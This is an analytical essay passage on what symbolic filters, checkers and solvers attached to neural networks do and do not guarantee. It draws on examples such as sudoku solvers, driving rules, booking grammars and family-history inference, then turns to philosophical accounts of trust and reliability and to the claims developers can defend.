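If someone replaced the driving network with a coin toss for each of the three variables, the filter would still exclude "green, clear, not forward", leaving seven equally likely combinations. The system would never break its rule, but it would drive through more than half of all red lights, because the car would go forward in four of the seven combinations whatever was on the road.

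The other designs' guarantees also hold when choices are random. If a program picks at random among the tokens that the grammar of bracketed sums permits, every finished text is a valid expression, though half of them are just x. If an agent opens and closes the hot-water tank's valve at random, the shield still keeps the water within its limits, but the agent no longer saves energy.

Kong and colleagues prove the same thing about their own framework. An answer reaches the user only if the checker has passed it or a symbolic solver has supplied it, so the rate of violations is zero whatever the network does. They call this "asymmetric trust" because the guarantee requires no trust in the network. In a sudoku with 30 clues, a random generator would have about a 1 in 5 × 10⁴⁸ chance of filling all 51 empty cells correctly. The solver would supply practically every answer, and users would still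 see only correct grids.

The filter's guarantee of zero violations is no evidence about how the network thinks. The same filter would remove every violation from the output of a network with structured representations, a network that had memorised its training examples, or a series of coin flips.

How often the filter has to intervene is more informative. Coin tosses produce the forbidden driving combination one time in eight, while a good network might produce it one time in ten thousand. A developer who reports only the violations that remain after filtering leaves out the number that measures the network's own behaviour. Kong and colleagues encourage benchmark designers to report, for each answer, whether a checker verified it, a symbolic fallback produced it, or nothing certified it. However, even a very low intervention rate would be evidence only of good behaviour.

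A filtered system is useful largely because of its network. Nobody would sell a car that drives by tossing coins, even with a filter on its output. The case for using the system therefore has to rest on evidence about the network, which the filter doesn't provide.

### When passing the check means being right

In a 2026 position paper for a machine-learning conference, Kong and colleagues argue that engineers should require symbolic checks or solvers when a task has hard constraints that someone can write down, when checking an answer takes much less computation than finding one, and when violations have serious consequences. Their examples include sudoku, scheduling, product configuration and compliance checking.

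Their leading example of an unaided network is AKOrN, a sudoku solver. According to *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024), which introduced it, the network solved 89.5% of puzzles harder than those it had trained on. It ran 128 steps from each of 4,096 random starting states, then chose among the resulting answers using a score it computed itself. Kong and colleagues propose checking each answer and passing the unsolved 10.5% of puzzles to a symbolic solver, which brings the total to 100%.

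Researchers have since built other networks for sudoku, so 89.5% may no longer be the best result. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) tests one on the same puzzles. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) uses a different, very difficult collection and reports two networks that solved every training puzzle but less than 73% of new ones. Kong and colleagues say they would give up their position if a purely neural system got its violation rate below 1% on puzzles harder than those it had trained on.

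Even if a network met this standard, a checker would still be useful because it tests the particular answer a user receives. A user who knows only that 99.9% of the network's answers are correct can't tell whether hers is among the 0.1% that are wrong.

The example is less persuasive as a reason to use a network, because the system would be faster without one. Kong and colleagues describe the 89.5% as taking a "fast neural path", but by their own figures a network needs about 10 milliseconds per puzzle, while a good symbolic solver needs about 42 microseconds for the hardest ones.

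Sudoku is also unusual because only one grid satisfies both the rules and the clues, so a grid that passes a check of both must be right. But the checking procedure that Kong and colleagues print in an appendix tests the rows, columns and boxes, not the clues. A program that returned the same valid grid for every puzzle would always pass this check and solve almost none of the puzzles. The omission is easy to fix, but it shows that a system can be fully certified and still useless if the specification lacks one requirement.

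In most tasks, the rules cover only part of what makes an answer good. Kong and colleagues discuss drug discovery, where a symbolic program can enforce the rules about how many bonds each atom forms, while a network estimates whether the molecule is toxic. They call such partial certification "strictly better than zero certification". This seems right as long as nobody assumes that an answer is good because it passes the rules. A molecule can obey every rule about bonds and still be poisonous, and a delivery route can meet every deadline and still be much longer than necessary.

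Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, built a system that helps experts write reports on damaged medical devices. A symbolic program checks dates, serial numbers and other structured details against the source, and can match dates written in different formats. For ordinary sentences, where no formal rule can decide whether a claim has support, a network scores how similar the claim is to the source. The system detected over 83% of invented structured details and 72% of invented claims in free text. Comparing two dates is simple and deterministic, so the system presumably missed some structured details because it sometimes fails to find them in the text or to match them with the right part of the source.

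### How much rejection reduces error

Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong, and 4 of the wrong ones break a rule. A filter that rejects rule-breaking answers leaves 96, of which 6 are wrong. The violation rate falls from 4% to 0%, but the error rate falls only from 10% to 6.25% (6/96).

The result depends on how many of the errors the rules can catch. After filtering, the violation rate is zero in every row of this table.

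| Wrong answers that break a rule (out of 10) | Answers left | Wrong answers left | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 4 | 96 | 6 | 6.25% |
| 9 | 91 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 90 | 0 | 0% |

Sudoku belongs in the last row. A grammar for bookings might belong near the top, since a model that confuses two passengers usually still gets the format right.

A filter that repairs answers can do better or worse than one that rejects them. If it replaces the four rule-breaking answers with correct ones, 6 of the 100 answers are wrong, but if all four replacements obey the rules and are still wrong, the total is 10. In the second case, the filter has removed no errors and has made four of them harder for users to notice, because they no longer break a rule.

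### From symbolic parts to a trustworthy system

A tempting argument goes like this:

1. Symbolic reasoning is trustworthy.
2. This system contains symbolic reasoning.
3. So this system is trustworthy.

The first premise is true in one sense. Valid reasoning never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and a correct solver always reasons validly. But the conclusion is about a whole system's answers, which also depend on what premises the solver receives and whether the system uses the solver for the answer in question. The argument therefore shifts the meaning of "trustworthy" from "validly inferred" to "true". Similarly, an accountant's calculator may add correctly, but her accounts will be wrong if she enters the wrong receipts, and they may also be wrong if she does half the sums in her head.

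*CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a solver can reach a wrong answer when a language model writes its premises. The model might invent an intermediate conclusion and add it to the solver's list of premises, from which the solver derives the rest. The result is the same wrong answer the model would have reached by using that invented conclusion in its own chain of reasoning, and it is just as convincing.

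Li and colleagues therefore restrict what the model may write. It can supply basic facts, but not the kinds of statement that only the rules should produce. In the family-history system, the network could write Parent(Dee, Ann) but not Older(Dee, Ann), which the solver would have to infer. This prevents the network from asserting the conclusion, though it could still get the parent wrong. To catch such mistakes, the system also checks facts against the source and withholds its answer if two runs of the model disagree. In a test on legal contracts, checking the source removed a quarter of the wrong answers on which both runs of one model had agreed, but it also left more questions unanswered. When a language model does the checking, however, it can misread the source in the same way as the model that produced the false fact. So Li and colleagues claim only that their certified conclusions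 follow from the premises the system admitted.

The conclusion would follow if we also assumed that every answer passes through the symbolic part, that the premises it receives are true, and that its rules cover everything that matters. But the conclusion would then depend almost entirely on these assumptions, which are about the network, the specification and the world, and nobody can establish them by showing that the system has a solver.

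Belle and Marcus offer a better argument, which doesn't treat a symbolic part as sufficient. They find it hard to see how anything other than a neurosymbolic approach could deal rigorously with correctness, unless one believes that larger networks will be enough. They argue that reliable answers about the world require an explicit model of it, which symbolic methods can provide. They also warn that these methods aren't "a magic solution for trustworthiness", partly because a formal specification may leave out harms that are hard to quantify.

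On this view, we can have reason not to rely on a system because it lacks any symbolic check, but adding a check does not by itself give us reason to rely on it. The argument is strongest where a single violation would be a disaster, because good average performance can't rule one out. It is weaker as a general claim. Kong and colleagues point out that a suitable last layer is enough to enforce some numerical constraints. For example, the standard layer that turns a network's scores into probabilities always makes them add up to one, so no separate solver has to check the sum. In many tasks, people also reasonably accept a low error rate without a guarantee.

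### Explanations that stop at the symbols

A symbolic part also seems to make a system easier to trust because we can inspect its steps. If the solver derives that Dee is older than Ann, it can output the fact and the rule it used. Marra and colleagues consider this a real advantage over training with a penalty such as semantic loss, which leaves no explicit symbolic step to inspect.

But, as Marra and colleagues stress, such an explanation doesn't cover how the network produced its symbols. Suppose a car's explanation for going is that the light was green and the road was clear. This may accurately describe what the symbolic part did with "green" and "clear", but it doesn't show whether the network responded to the traffic light or to a green shop sign behind it.

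Bembenek and Murray give the example of a network that is given a handwritten 3 and 5 and reads both as 4. The system then outputs 8 and explains that 4 + 4 = 8. The answer is right and the explanation accurately describes the calculation, but the sum on the page was 3 + 5. Someone who saw only the answer and the explanation would have no reason to suspect an error. If engineers later changed the program from addition to subtraction, the system would answer 0 instead of −2.

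Another problem with filters is that the rule an explanation cites may have made no difference. When the driving network gave forward a probability of 0.6, the car would have gone with or without the rule, so saying that it went because the rule required it would be misleading. An honest explanation must include what the system would have done without the filter, which is easy to compute and should perhaps be logged.

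To explain what the network contributes, researchers have to experiment inside it, and a filter doesn't reduce that work.

### What classical cognition would add

Suppose such research had shown that the network itself was classical. Users would gain something that no final check could give them.

If researchers knew that the family-history network applied "parents are older than their children" because of the rule's form, they could predict its conclusions about a new person before testing any. If the network had instead learned a separate response for each family member, they would have to test every pair. Users could also trace a conclusion back past the symbols that leave the network, through the premises and inferences inside it.

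These would be good but insufficient reasons to rely on a system more, because a classical program can contain false premises. Suppose the engineers count step-parents as parents. A woman of 30 who marries a man of 60 may have a stepson of 35. A program with the rule that parents are older than their children will conclude that she is older than her stepson. It will make the same mistake about every such family, because its structure makes it apply a false rule as reliably as a true one. The mistake is at least easy to find and correct, since it comes from a single formula.

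A classical system can still perceive the world incorrectly or pursue goals that nobody would endorse. And a system can deserve trust without being classical. A network that has worked well for years in conditions its engineers understand may be safer to depend on than a perfectly logical program whose premises nobody has checked. So Fodor and Pylyshyn's question about cognition is connected to the practical question about trust, but answering yes to one doesn't settle the other.

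### Trust, reliance and reliability

Philosophers often distinguish trusting something from merely relying on it. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) draws on Annette Baier, who held that to trust someone is to rely on their goodwill, not just on their dependable habits. We may rely on a neighbour to leave for work at eight without supposing he does it for our sake. An AI system has no goodwill towards its users, so on this account it isn't a proper object of trust. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) quotes a definition on which merely relying on technology means acting "in light of the probability that technology will perform successfully".

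Whether AI can be trusted at all is still disputed. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) recounts that when a European Commission expert group published its guidelines for trustworthy AI, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called the term conceptual nonsense. Others have adapted theories of trust to AI. The dispute matters little for a filter, which is about as purely a dependable mechanism as anyone could build. A filter can justify reliance rather than trust, and the practical question is what we may rely on it for.

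People can have at least three kinds of reason to rely on a system: a proof that it has some property, a record of good performance, and an understanding of how it works.

| Reason to rely on a system | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proven property | Every output obeys the formal rule, even for unfamiliar inputs | Everything the rule doesn't cover, and cases in which the proof's assumptions fail |
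| Track record | Average performance on whatever the testers measured, including perception | Conditions unlike those of the tests, and whether a particular answer is right |
| Understood mechanism | Predictions about new cases, and warnings about where the system will fail | The parts of the mechanism that nobody has examined |

A proof is the strongest of these grounds for trust within its scope, but that scope can be very small. A track record can cover things that nobody knows how to specify, such as whether a summary is misleading, but it may not hold when conditions change, as when SATNet's performance collapsed on sudokus with fewer clues. Understanding the mechanism helps us judge whether to trust a network in new conditions, but it can also give us reason to rely on the network less, for example if it turns out to represent pedestrians as red lights.

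The philosopher Juan Durán argues that we can be justified in believing an algorithm's output without understanding its mechanism. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) defends "computational reliabilism", the view that someone is justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm must tend to produce true outputs, not just have produced them in the past. Evidence of reliability can come from outside the algorithm: formal methods, measurements of performance, the skills of the experts who built it, and scrutiny by other scientists. Durán compares this to a microscope, which scientists consider reliable partly because its makers used the laws of optics and partly because trained observers can assess what it shows.

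A filter fits this account because a formal proof about its outputs is one of Durán's indicators of reliability. It can also meet the stricter demand for transparency, at least for a single property. *Grounds for trust* (2019), an earlier statement of the view, calls a process opaque to a person who can't survey all the steps of its justification. The calculations of a large network are opaque to everyone in this sense, but a user can check a completed sudoku in a few minutes, which gives her a justification for the answer that she can follow herself.

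Durán also gives an example in which good performance doesn't justify believing a network's output. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to classify people as criminals or non-criminals by their faces. It scored about 0.95 on a standard measure of accuracy. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy dropped to 48%, so the original network had evidently found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that this still doesn't justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal on the basis of his face. Engineers could add a filter guaranteeing that the system gives every photograph exactly one label, or that it never labels a child, but the remaining labels would still be unjustified.

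Durán's account doesn't explain in detail how an indicator makes an algorithm reliable, so a developer can't use it to decide how much weight to give a filter compared with, say, a year of testing. But it suggests a sensible division of labour. The proof establishes that the outputs obey the intended rules if the conditions hold, and other methods provide evidence about whether they do. Tests on labelled images can show how often the network recognises a green light, experiments inside the network can show what it responds to, and people who know the roads can judge whether the rule is right.

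### What a developer can claim

A defensible claim includes the rule, the conditions and what the filter acts on. The numbers in the fourth row come from the imaginary system with 100 answers.

| System | A claim the developer could defend | A claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Driving filter | "The system never outputs 'not forward' together with 'green' and 'clear'." | "The car understands the rules of the road." |
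| Booking grammar | "Every completed booking contains two names and a date in the required format." | "The system can't make booking errors." |
| Tank shield | "The tank won't overflow or run dry as long as the flow stays within the stated limits." | "The tank is guaranteed safe." |
| Filter that rejects answers | "The system withholds every answer that breaks these rules. In our tests, it withheld 4% of answers, and 6.25% of the rest were wrong." | "With zero violations, our answers are reliable." |
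| Sudoku with a fallback | "Every grid satisfies the rules and the clues. The network solved 89.5% of the harder test puzzles, and a solver did the rest." | "Our network has mastered sudoku." |
| Family-history checker | "Each conclusion follows from our rules and the facts that the network reported." | "Each conclusion is provably true, and you can see exactly how the AI reached it." |

When developers can't prove that a whole system meets its requirements, Marra and colleagues suggest that they give a bound on the probability of failure, certify individual components, or state the operating conditions under which a guarantee holds. The word "perceived", which Bembenek and Murray use for the digits, also helps make clear what is guaranteed. "The car always goes when it perceives a green light and a clear road" accurately describes a car that sometimes misreads the light, and the word "perceives"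 gives the buyer a reason to ask how often that happens.
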